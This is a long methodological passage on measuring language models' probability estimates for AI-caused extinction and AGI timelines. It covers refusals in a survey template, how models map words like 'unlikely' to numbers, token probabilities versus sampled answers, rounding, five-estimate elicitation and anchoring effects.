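Of the 110 calls without a valid answer, 70 were technical failures, 36 were replies without usable JSON and four had missing or invalid values. The 36 could include refusals as well as broken or incomplete JSON. If all 40 non-technical failures were refusals, they would make up 1.2% of calls. Some technical failures might also be refusals, for example if a provider's filter blocked the question, so these categories are not enough to calculate a refusal rate.

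Half of the 110 failures came from the eight models that Kauk left out of the analysis. Six of those eight never gave a valid answer. They may have consistently refused, or problems with the platform or the template may have caused their failures. The 241 models in the analysis produced the other 55 failures in 3,265 calls.

Valid answers can also contain hedges. In 419 of them, about 13%, the model put other text around the JSON despite the instruction not to. Any disclaimer in that text, or doubt in the explanation field, had no effect on the number Kauk recorded.

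Kauk's figure of 96.7% usable answers therefore measures how often models completed a form, which may be far more often than they would give a number in conversation. Answers can vary even with the same model, as when a user got a range from Claude in 2024 but couldn't get any number in a fresh session. A researcher could measure how much the template reduced refusals by asking the same models the same question in plain text, in the existing template and in a template with a "decline to answer" option, and comparing the refusal rates.

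### What number "unlikely" stands for

If a model says that extinction is "unlikely", a reader might try to convert the word into a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models do this. They asked each model ten times for a number between 0 and 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The prompts did not apply the expressions to AI risk or any other event. They compared the answers with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of human readers.

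The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among humans. The human average is misleading because some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50. The statement "AGI by 2035 is possible" therefore gives almost no information about the probability.

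For other words, the size of the upward shift can be estimated from pairs of opposites. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for humans, so the models' numbers are roughly five points higher per word. The shift may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive. Someone who reads "unlikely" as people usually do would probably infer a lower number than the model gives for the word. Five points matter here because most models' estimates of extinction risk are close to 10%.

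They also tested the conversion in both directions by giving a model a number, asking for a phrase to describe it, and then asking in a separate query what number the phrase represents. The average difference between the two numbers was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for the small model Llama 3 8B. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did worse.

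Part of the error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only *k* different numbers has an average error of at least 25/*k* points, or about 1.7 points for the 15 numbers that GPT-5.5 used. The starting numbers came from the whole scale, so few were in the low range where most p(doom) estimates fall, and the error there could be larger or smaller. Even a consistent model might use "very unlikely" for both 4% and 9%, and a reader could not tell which number the phrase stood for.

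The surrounding sentence could also matter. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Belem and colleagues that a model gives the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement the model treats as true. A conversion table based on isolated words might therefore give the wrong number for "unlikely" in "human extinction is unlikely".

### What the missing answers could change

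Suppose a researcher asks 100 models for p(doom), and 30 refuse. The median of the 70 answers may differ from the median if all 100 had answered.

The median of 100 answers lies between the 50th and 51st when they are put in order. If all 30 refusers would have given lower numbers than everyone else, they would fill the 30 lowest places, and the overall median would lie between the 20th and 21st of the 70 known answers, at about their 29th percentile. If all 30 would have given higher numbers, it would lie between the 50th and 51st of the 70, at about their 71st percentile. Without an assumption about the refusers, the overall median could be anywhere between these limits.

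More generally, if a share *r* of the models refuses, and *r* is less than half, the overall median lies between these two quantiles of the known answers:

(0.5 − *r*) / (1 − *r*) and 0.5 / (1 − *r*).

If at least half of the models refuse, the known answers don't limit what the median could be. The same calculation applies to a single model that refuses in some of its runs.

How much this matters depends on the spread of the answers. If the 70 known answers followed a bell curve with a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, as in Kauk's study, the overall median would be between about 7.4% and 12.6%. The mean could shift much more. If the 70 known answers averaged 10% and the missing answers could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall mean could be from 7% to 37%.

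In Kauk's data, six models never gave a valid answer, compared with 241 in the analysis. Including them could move the median no further than the 49th or 51st percentile of the existing estimates. But these limits account only for models that failed to complete the template. A model that would refuse in a chat but wrote 0.1 in the template counts as having answered.

The median of the known answers would be a fair estimate for all the models if refusing were unrelated to the number a model would give. But refusals may cluster by developer, because models from the same company often share training methods. If one developer's models tend to refuse and would also give unusually high estimates, that median will be too low, and adding models from other developers won't correct it.

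Hedged answers can narrow the possible range of the overall median. Suppose 70 of 100 models give numbers, all above 5%, while 20 say "below 5%" and ten refuse. The median for all 100 must then lie between about the 29th and 43rd percentiles of the 70 numbers. If a researcher recorded the 20 hedges as missing, the range would extend up to about the 71st percentile.

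## Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated samples

When a model answers the extinction question with a number, a researcher can record that number, look up the probability the model assigned to each possible number just before it wrote one, or ask the question many times and tabulate the answers. These three methods can give very different figures for the same model and question.

### One question, three readouts

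If the model writes *n* percent in a single answer, its stated probability is *n*/100.

The token probability belongs to the text of the number. Let *x* stand for everything in the model's context when it starts to write the number, including the question, the instructions and any reasoning so far. The token probability is then *P*(*n* | *x*). Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, calculate it over a single token for each whole number from 0 to 100. They take the model's scores *z*₀ to *z*₁₀₀ for those tokens, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and compute

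*q*(*n*) = exp(*z*ₙ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *j* runs from 0 to 100.

These 101 values add up to 1, and the expected answer is Σₙ *n* × *q*(*n*).

The sampled answer distribution comes from repetition. If *m* runs of the same question produce the number *n* in *m*ₙ of them, its share is

*f*(*n*) = *m*ₙ / *m*.

If a model writes a number immediately and is sampled at temperature 1, *f*(*n*) approaches *q*(*n*) as the number of runs grows. If the model reasons first, *f*(*n*) instead approaches the average of *q*(*n*) over the reasoning texts, and the answers may form clusters.

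Suppose a model has to complete "My estimate in percent is", and assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the answers 5, 10, 15 and 20. In a separate conversation, the same model is asked whether AI will cause human extinction, "yes or no", and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.02.

| What the researcher records | Result |
|---|---|
| One stated probability | 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, depending on the run |
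| Most likely answer | 10% |
| Expected answer | 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 20 = 11% |
| Standard deviation over many runs | 4.4 percentage points |
| Token probability of "10" | 50% |
| Token probability of "yes" | 2% |

All of these describe one model on one subject, and someone could present any of the percentages as "the probability the model gives". The most likely answer and the expected answer are close here only because the four numbers are close together. If a model wrote 1% in 60% of its runs and 50% in the rest, its most likely answer would be 1% and its expected answer 20.6%.

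### Why neither the 2% nor the spread is the risk

The share of "yes" answers to a yes-or-no question mostly shows which side of 50% an estimate falls on. A person who puts extinction at 10% should say "no", because "no" is nine times as likely to be right. A hundred people with that estimate would all say "no", and if they all moved to 60%, they would all say "yes".

A model that imitates human writing could reach 0.02 in another way. Suppose 2% of writers put the risk at 90% and the rest put it at 8%. Their average estimate is just under 10%, but only 2% of them would answer "yes". A model that correctly predicted what they write would therefore give "yes" a probability of 0.02.

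Training a model on thousands of yes-or-no forecasts with known outcomes might make its probability for the word "yes" match how often the events happen. Anyone could test this on new questions, but without such a test, 0.02 can be read only as the probability of a word.

The spread of stated numbers measures how much the answer varies between runs, not the risk of extinction or the doubt about that estimate. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.4 points, and half of the runs produce 10%, so a run has a 50% chance of giving that particular answer. A model that writes 10% every time has a spread of zero, but its answer is still a one-in-ten chance of extinction. It could also write a 90% interval of 1% to 40% in every run, as Kauk's prompt would allow, which would indicate great doubt about the 10% even though the answer never varied.

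Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, separates these two kinds of uncertainty by measuring both in bits. For an event with probability *p*, the uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

An event with a 10% probability has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a model always writes 10%, the entropy of its probabilities for the next number is 0 bits. A model that writes 0.1% half the time and 0.2% the other half has 1 bit of uncertainty about the number but about 0.02 bits about the event.

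Run-to-run spread is actually a flaw in a forecaster. If the true probability is *η* and the model writes *n* percent with probability *q*(*n*), its expected Brier score is

*η*(1 − *η*) + Σₙ *q*(*n*) × (*n*/100 − *η*)².

No forecaster can remove the first term, and the second is zero only if every answer equals *η*. If the true risk is 10%, a model that always writes 10% has an expected score of 0.090, slightly better than the 0.092 of the model in the example. Li and colleagues use this score to train models to state the probability that their answers to factual questions are correct. They prove that the score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance. Perfect training of this kind would eliminate the spread in the model's answers but would not make the event any less uncertain.

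### Fifty sampled years are not a forecast

The confusion is easier to fall into with dates, because a list of sampled years looks like a probability distribution over years. Suppose a model, asked for cumulative probabilities, gives AGI a 10% chance by 2029, 25% by 2032, 50% by 2037 and 75% by 2055, with the remaining 25% for later or never. Someone else asks it 50 times for "the year AGI will arrive" and gets 2035 in 28 runs, 2037 in 10 and 2040 in 12.

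Each of the fifty years is a central estimate, so their spread shows almost nothing about how far the actual date might fall from the centre. Reading them as a forecast would rule out AGI before 2035 and guarantee it by 2040, whereas the cumulative answers imply roughly a 35% chance by 2034 and only about 54% by 2040.

Leaving aside the possibility that AGI never arrives, the variance of the arrival year *Y* has two parts:

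Var(*Y*) = average of Var(*Y* | run) + variance of E(*Y* | run).

The first part is the uncertainty within each run's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between runs. If each answer is the mean of that run's forecast, the spread of the sampled years measures only the second part. If a model answered 2035 fifty times, the sampled years would have no spread, even if each answer was the mean of a forecast ranging from next year to the end of the century.

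The question "What year?" also doesn't specify whether the model should give the most likely year, the median or the mean. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes first, then the median, then the mean. If the forecast includes any chance that AGI never arrives, the mean has no finite value.

A forecast distribution requires quantiles, such as the years by which the model gives a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or cumulative probabilities for several fixed years. Repetition is still useful. If run *k* gives *F*ₖ(*y*) as the probability of AGI by year *y*, the average over *m* runs is

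*F*(*y*) = (1/*m*) Σₖ *F*ₖ(*y*).

If half the runs give 20% by 2035 and half give 60%, this average is 40%. It includes both the uncertainty within each run and the disagreement between runs.

A model asked for cumulative probabilities can contradict itself by giving an event a lower probability by 2035 than by 2030. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, checked this kind of ordering on prediction-market questions, such as whether bitcoin would end a year above $200,000 or above $220,000. For each of 21 models and settings, between 90.1% and 99.9% of neighbouring pairs were in a permissible order. GPT-4o's figure was 93%. A date forecast with five years has four such pairs, so at that rate about a quarter of GPT-4o's forecasts would contain an impossible fall if errors were independent. The check is lenient, because a model that gives 40% for every year passes.

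### Getting hold of the probabilities

Models don't always have one token per number. A tokenizer might split "15" into "1" and "5", and then the first token can mislead. In the example above, "1" would have a probability of 0.7, since both 10 and 15 begin with it, and a careless reader could take this as strong support for 1%. The probability of 10% is

*P*("1") × *P*("0" after "1") × *P*(the number ends after "10").

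Decimals make this problem worse. Kauk asked for a number between 0 and 1, so nearly every answer would begin with a zero and a decimal point, and the first token would carry hardly any information about the estimate.

Splitting a number into several tokens also means that temperature zero may not produce the most likely number. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.30, 10 and 15 each 0.25, and 12 a probability of 0.20. The most likely number is 5, but the most likely first digit is "1", with a probability of 0.70. Software that always picks the most likely token will therefore write 10 or 15 instead of 5.

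The formula from Li and colleagues has a different weakness. It rescales the probabilities of the number tokens so that they total 100%, however small they were originally. If a model puts 90% of its probability on words that begin a refusal and 10% on numbers, the result doesn't show that the model was likely to refuse.

Many commercial providers don't return log-probabilities, so the calculation can't be done for their models, and others return them only for the few most likely tokens. Jhang's main comparison covers 15 combinations of model and settings, but the token measurements come from only two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, and cover only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

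Repeated sampling is the usual substitute, and the number of samples needed depends on the quantity being estimated. With the example's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the average of 1,000 answers has a standard error of only 0.14 points. Betley and colleagues collected that many answers for each combination of model and prompt. Small token probabilities are harder to estimate. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, ten runs will produce no "yes" 82% of the time, and estimating that probability to within a percentage point takes about 750 runs.

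The runs must also use a temperature of 1. A lower setting, such as the 0.6 that Jhang used for many of the models, makes the spread of answers narrower than the token probabilities imply.

Researchers need a rule for finding the number in an answer. Betley and colleagues had another model extract it. Jhang used software that looked for the last line in a fixed format. An earlier version of that software could parse only 58% of first answers from OLMo 2, a small open model, while the revised version parsed 98.9%. A distribution based on only the 58% could easily be unrepresentative.

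Reasoning creates the hardest problem for measuring token probabilities, because the reasoning may already contain the number the model will give as its answer. If the reasoning ends with "so about 10% seems right", the probability of then writing "10" in the answer will be close to 1, because it is the probability of copying the number correctly.

This effect can be large, as in Jhang's data. When asked to list five estimates with weights, GPT-4.1 mini often drafted them in prose before copying them into the required lines. The uncertainty about the first digits in those lines averaged 0.12 bits. It averaged 1.3 bits when the prompt allowed only a bare JSON object, with no room for a draft. Someone comparing these two figures might conclude that the model was far more certain in the first case, although the model and the questions were the same.

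### The same answer after different prompts

A token probability can also change when the answer doesn't. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this for factual questions, where a model's confidence means the probability that its answer is correct. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether stated or token probabilities better predict correctness.

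Kim and Kang used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 questions. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. For every question, they then kept the same answer, stated probability and judgment of whether the answer was right, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token probability.

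In one condition, that text was the bare question. In another, it was the original prompt with its request for a guess and a probability. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the token score was the geometric mean,

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T)^(1/*T*),

so that long answers don't score lower just for being long.

Kim and Kang compared the scores using the expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten bins by score, took the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The gap between the two methods is the stated probability's error minus the token score's error.

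With the bare question, the gap averaged .304 in size across the 20 combinations. Switching to the original prompt changed it by an average of .287. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 combinations, and in eight of those the ranking of the two methods reversed.

| Score | Average score | Average calibration error | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
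| Token score after the bare question | .149 | .309 | .568 |
| Token score after the original prompt | .732 | .308 | .757 |
| Stated probability | – | .433 | .702 |

The two token scores have almost the same average error, despite the shift of .287, because the scores are usually too low after the bare question and they are too high after the original prompt. An average score of .732 is close for a model that gets 70% of a set right, but .149 is closer for one that gets 30% right. The changes in error therefore cancel when averaged across combinations, even though most of them are large.

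The last column improved in all 20 combinations when Kim and Kang used the original prompt. That column depends only on the order of the scores, so the preceding text changed which answers looked more certain than others and didn't just raise or lower the scores overall.

Most of the shift came from the instruction. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply changed the calibration gap by .031 on average, while adding an instruction to give only a short guess changed it by .175. Going from that short instruction to the full confidence prompt changed the gap by only .113, and the gap did not clearly change sign under any combination. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

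Stated probabilities had problems too. Kim and Kang supplied an answer to a trivia question and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. Two correct spellings of the same answer got probabilities that differed by .114 on average, while a correct answer got only .056 more than another model's plausible wrong answer.

None of these experiments involved forecasts, reasoning before the answer or closed commercial models, so there is no basis for applying the .287 to p(doom). The token probability of "Paris" after a question about France's capital might also reflect the model's confidence in that answer, but the token probability of "10" after a question about extinction can't be read as the probability of extinction. Extinction questions also have no answer key, so a calibration error can't be computed.

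The probability of a forecast token also depends on the preceding text, because a token probability is by definition conditional on that text. A report that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 should therefore include the whole prompt. It is unclear how strong the dependence would be for a yes-or-no forecast. When Kim and Kang had models choose a lettered option, the calibration shift was .057 or less for four of the five models, and the method that ranked answers better never changed. A one-word forecast is closer to a lettered choice than to a free-text trivia answer, which is some reason to expect a smaller effect.

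### Round numbers

Stated probabilities cluster at a few values. Jhang cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' confidence in their own answers was mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% gave a confidence below 50%. Stated confidence clustered at high values for wrong answers too.

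The habit of using only a few values might carry over from mathematics to extinction, but the high values don't, since a p(doom) of 90% is rare. People also tend to use only a few values. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) draws on research into how people use numbers and notes that they treat multiples of 5 as round. A speaker who says 65% usually means "about 65%", while 52% implies precision. People also choose round numbers when they don't know the exact value and want to commit less. If a model follows the same convention, its 10% could mean anything between 7.5% and 12.5%.

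The preference for round numbers depends on the task. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models pick from a range. When the range was 1 to 100, models without instruction tuning, a form of post-training, picked multiples of 10 about as often as uniform random choice would. Instruction-tuned models almost never picked them, even though the same kind of training produces assistants that write "10%" as an estimate. A high token probability for "10" therefore reflects the model's habits in choosing numbers as well as whatever it has learned about AI risk.

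Rounding matters more for p(doom) than for most forecasts. When answers are rounded to the nearest 5%, the step from 5% to 10% doubles the stated risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament would become 0% and 5%. Rounding can also make a model's answers look more consistent than they are, because runs that would otherwise give 8.2%, 9.6% and 11.1% all come out as 10%. Kauk told models to use as many decimal places as they needed, which removes one reason to round but doesn't remove the tendency to do so.

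Further training may not fix this easily. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can only reward numbers the model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that it pushes a model towards or away from any value by an amount at most proportional to the probability the model already gives that value. In their theoretical case, a model that writes one number 99% of the time would barely be pushed towards better ones. In practice, a model they trained with a calibration reward got 39.1% fewer problems right on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

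### Five weighted estimates in one answer

One proposed remedy is to ask for several estimates at once. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang compared a single stated probability with five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model considered that estimate. If the estimates are *e*₁ to *e*₅ and the weights *w*₁ to *w*₅, the result is

Σₖ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ.

The questions were about everyday scenes. Each model read a short description and gave the probability of a statement about it. In separate calls, the model gave the probability again after reading one extra sentence that should raise or lower it. Jhang counted answers of 5% or less or 95% or more as extreme, and measured how many percentage points the probability moved in the expected direction.

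| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Change in movement with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | −13.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | −7.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | −2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 points | −3.7 points |
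| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 points | +0.5 points |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The format also made the numbers less coarse. OLMo 2 left its probability unchanged after 29% of the extra sentences when it gave one estimate, but after only about 1% when it gave five. Many of the new changes went the wrong way, though, which raised the share of wrong-way changes from about 16% to 40%, and OLMo 2's average response to evidence fell by more than two thirds. That response fell much less in the larger commercial models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no clear drop.

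The dataset records which direction the probabilities should have moved but not how far, so a smaller movement could be an improvement if the single estimates moved too far. The increase in movements in the wrong direction is harder to see as an improvement.

Fewer extreme answers are not obviously better for p(doom). Under Jhang's definition, both 1% and the median researcher's 5% are extreme. A format that pulls low numbers towards the middle could raise a model's p(doom) without adding information about AI. Low probabilities are vulnerable to this because they can move much further up than down. If a model lists 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10% with weights of 0.1, 0.25, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is about 2.1%, about twice the 1% estimate that has the largest weight.

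The five estimates aren't independent samples either, because the model conditions each one on those before it. When Jhang repeated the same call, the average difference between Qwen3 8B's answers fell from 9.6 points with one estimate to 7.7 with five, while OLMo 2's rose from 7.7 to 9.5. Asking for five estimates is therefore not a reliable substitute for running the model five times.

The spread of estimates within one answer is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. When Jhang dropped the request for weights, the standard deviation of the five estimates fell from 15.2 to 6.6 points for GPT-4o mini and from 22.3 to 7.9 for GPT-4.1 mini. In several larger models, the spread narrowed after new evidence, as a measure of uncertainty should, but by less than three points.

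A second study, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), tested the format on problems, some of which have known correct answers. In one recorded example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

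The weighted average of the five estimates is 1.925%, the plain average is 2.3%, the weighted median is 2%, and the average of the two estimates tied for the highest weight is 1.5%. A researcher who asks for five estimates therefore has to decide in advance how to combine them. Otherwise, they could choose among these four results after seeing them.

The benefits in that study were inconsistent. Only 11 of 45 preregistered tests across several kinds of judgment error confirmed an effect in a definite direction. The only effect that clearly exceeded the threshold for being meaningful was an increase in error.

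A follow-up experiment tested the effects of asking for weights and of using them to average the estimates separately, and found that the harm in these tasks came from asking for them. Compared with asking for five estimates without weights, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on problems that require Bayes' rule and by 2.05 points on questions that describe the same quantity in different ways. It also widened the gap between answers to equivalent descriptions by 3.88 points. Using the weighted average of the same five numbers instead of the plain average changed each measure by less than 0.07 points.

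The averaging method did matter on the everyday scenes. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, lost 2.9 points of movement with the weighted average and 7.0 with the plain average. The two results don't establish a general rule for p(doom), and neither study included questions about AI risk.

### When the method makes little difference

On real forecasting questions, the wording of the prompt doesn't seem to matter much. Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi and scores models once the outcomes are known. They tested five models on 100 events with the normal prompt, a shorter version, a longer one and one rewritten by another model.

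GPT-5's Brier score was 0.165 with the normal prompt and between 0.159 and 0.162 with the other three. For all five models, the scores changed by about 0.01 or less. Averaging the forecasts from all four prompts did not help substantially, because the forecasts were already similar. Asking separately for the probability of "yes" and of "no", and combining the two as ½ × (*p*(yes) + 1 − *p*(no)), improved calibration for four of the five models. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models lean towards "yes".

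Forecasts were much worse when repeated yes-or-no answers replaced the stated number. Yang and colleagues asked each model ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. The Brier scores were between 0.231 and 0.267, compared with 0.165 to 0.196 for stated numbers under the normal prompt. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so at least one model did worse than that. Weighting each "yes" or "no" by the model's stated confidence in it improved the scores to between 0.181 and 0.214.

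Part of the problem is that the share of "yes" in ten answers can only be a multiple of 10%. A more basic problem is that a forecaster who puts an event at 30% answers "no" every time, so the share of "yes" is 0%. If 30% is the correct probability, the expected Brier score is then 0.30 instead of 0.21. For extinction, the same method would give nearly every model in Kauk's study a p(doom) of zero.

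The stability across prompts is reassuring for anyone who relies on stated numbers, but it is weak evidence that small probabilities are stable. If an event has a true probability of 10%, forecasting 20% instead of 10% worsens the expected Brier score by only (0.20 − 0.10)² = 0.01. A change of wording could double every such forecast and still stay within the variation that Yang and colleagues found. Models in Prophet Arena also normally receive recent news and the current market price, so every version of the prompt gives them the same number to start from, whereas a bare question about extinction or AGI includes no market price.

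## Anchoring on numbers in the conversation

Prophet Arena's prompts include a market price. A forecaster ought to use it because it summarises what traders with money at stake believe, but should ignore the same number if it came from a raffle ticket. Yang and colleagues found that most models' forecasts stay close to the market price, although the models treat outcomes as almost certain less often than the market does.

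Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel that stopped on 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

Conversations about p(doom) can contain both informative and irrelevant numbers. "Roman Yampolskiy says 99%. What's your estimate?" includes some evidence, though perhaps little that is new to a model trained on published estimates. If the user asked earlier for help with a 15% tip, that number has nothing to do with extinction. "Is it higher or lower than 50%?" is harder to classify. People tend to ask about numbers they find plausible, so a model could reasonably take the 50% as a hint.

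### The anchoring index

To measure the pull, researchers ask the same question after a low anchor and after a high one. The anchoring index is

(answer after high anchor − answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

If a model puts p(doom) at 6% after an anchor of 1% and at 18% after an anchor of 50%, the index is (18 − 6) / (50 − 1) ≈ 0.24. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did.

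The index can also be read as a weight. Suppose a model averages its own estimate *p* with the anchor *a*, giving the anchor a weight of *w*:

answer = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wa*.

Subtracting the low-anchor answer from the high-anchor answer cancels *p*, so the index equals *w*. In the example, the model gives the anchor 24% of the weight, and both answers are consistent with a *p* of about 7.6%. A model should give no weight to a random number and some weight to an expert's estimate, but the index doesn't measure how much weight the estimate deserves.

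An index in percentage points can make a large effect on a small probability look small. If random anchors of 1% and 50% moved the answer from 1% to 2%, the index would be only 0.02, although the stated risk had doubled. Computing the index from the logarithms of the anchors and answers would give ln 2 / ln 50 ≈ 0.18.

### Do larger models and reasoning help?

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the questions, and people checked them. For 60 of the 100 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, for instance whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gave its own number. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114. Most models were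 asked each question 100 times per condition.

They counted a comparison question as anchored if the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For an irrelevant number, the difference had to be significant and the answers had to change by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
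|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Huang and colleagues put the index in human studies at around 0.4 to 0.6. Six of the 11 models scored within or above that range, while GPT-4o and both reasoning models scored below it. The averages are somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign when a model's answers moved away from the anchor.

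The difference between the last two columns matters more for p(doom). Irrelevant numbers affected the strongest models' answers far less often than numbers in comparison questions did, as we would expect if the comparison effect comes partly from models treating the number as a hint. The two columns use different criteria, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The evidence from humans is also weaker for numbers that just happen to be nearby. A much larger replication of one study from a 2008 paper on such incidental anchors found no effect, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*.

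The reasoning models in the table also differ from the others in size and training, so reasoning may not explain why they seem to anchor less. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by testing reasoning models against closely related models that answer without reasoning. For GPT-5.1, the comparison was the same model with reasoning switched off. The study covered six biases, with five managerial decisions for each, and ran each version of a decision ten times per model and setting.

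All seven models moved towards the anchor, by an average of 16% of the response scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. This shift is measured from the answer without an anchor, so it isn't directly comparable with the index. More reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring. Asking a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered the shift on all five anchoring items, but by only 1.5% of the scale, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

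Kraishan's test can't rule out a benefit from long reasoning. GPT-5.1 used only about 118 reasoning tokens per answer whichever limit Kraishan requested, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used well over 1,000, but Kraishan couldn't switch reasoning off in either model.

### Anchors inside small models

Researchers can see the probabilities that small open models assign to possible answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) calculated the probability that six such models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100% and took the expected value. The questions were similar to Tversky and Kahneman's and used the same anchors of 10 and 65, but were about other groups of countries. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the totals because the models might have seen it in training.

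The median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 in the 1974 experiment. Dividing both by the 55 points between the anchors gives indices of about 0.13 and 0.36. This is only a rough comparison because the human figure comes from a single question. The models also varied widely, and some of Llama 2 7B's answers moved in the opposite direction from the anchor.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a model through which an anchor influences its answer. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, including the correct one and both anchors. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine showing one of the anchors. In a control version, they replaced the number with a string of Xs with the same number of tokens.

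For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, the low anchor lowered the expected answer by 14% of the range of options, and the high anchor raised it by 20%. The options ran roughly from one anchor to the other, so adding the two shifts gives an approximate index of 0.34. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the same sum is 0.09.

Owusu and colleagues then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on how much the model favored the correct answer over the anchor. They kept the top-ranked connections at their values from the control prompt and set everything else to its values from the anchored prompt. If the model went back to favoring the correct answer, those connections were important for carrying the anchor's effect.

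Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways within a model, sharing about two thirds of the top 5% of connections. Post-training changed which connections mattered. With low anchors, the top 5% restored 92% of the lost lead in the base Qwen model when Owusu and colleagues ranked connections using that model, but only 29% when they used the ranking from the instruction-tuned version. An update to an assistant could therefore change how it responds to anchors, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

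Owusu and colleagues report that an earlier paper by two of them, *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026), found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Resisting an anchor therefore doesn't show that a model is accurate. If the pattern extends to p(doom), a model that writes 10% in nearly every run should be harder to move than one whose answers range from 3% to 20%, regardless of which is closer to the truth.

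### The newest models

Most of these models are too old to be much evidence about current assistants. GPT-2, one of the six models in Valencia-Clavijo's study, dates from 2019, and the models whose internals Owusu and colleagues examined are small ones from 2024. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are about a year old. The best recent evidence comes from Jhang, who tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, among others, in October 2026.

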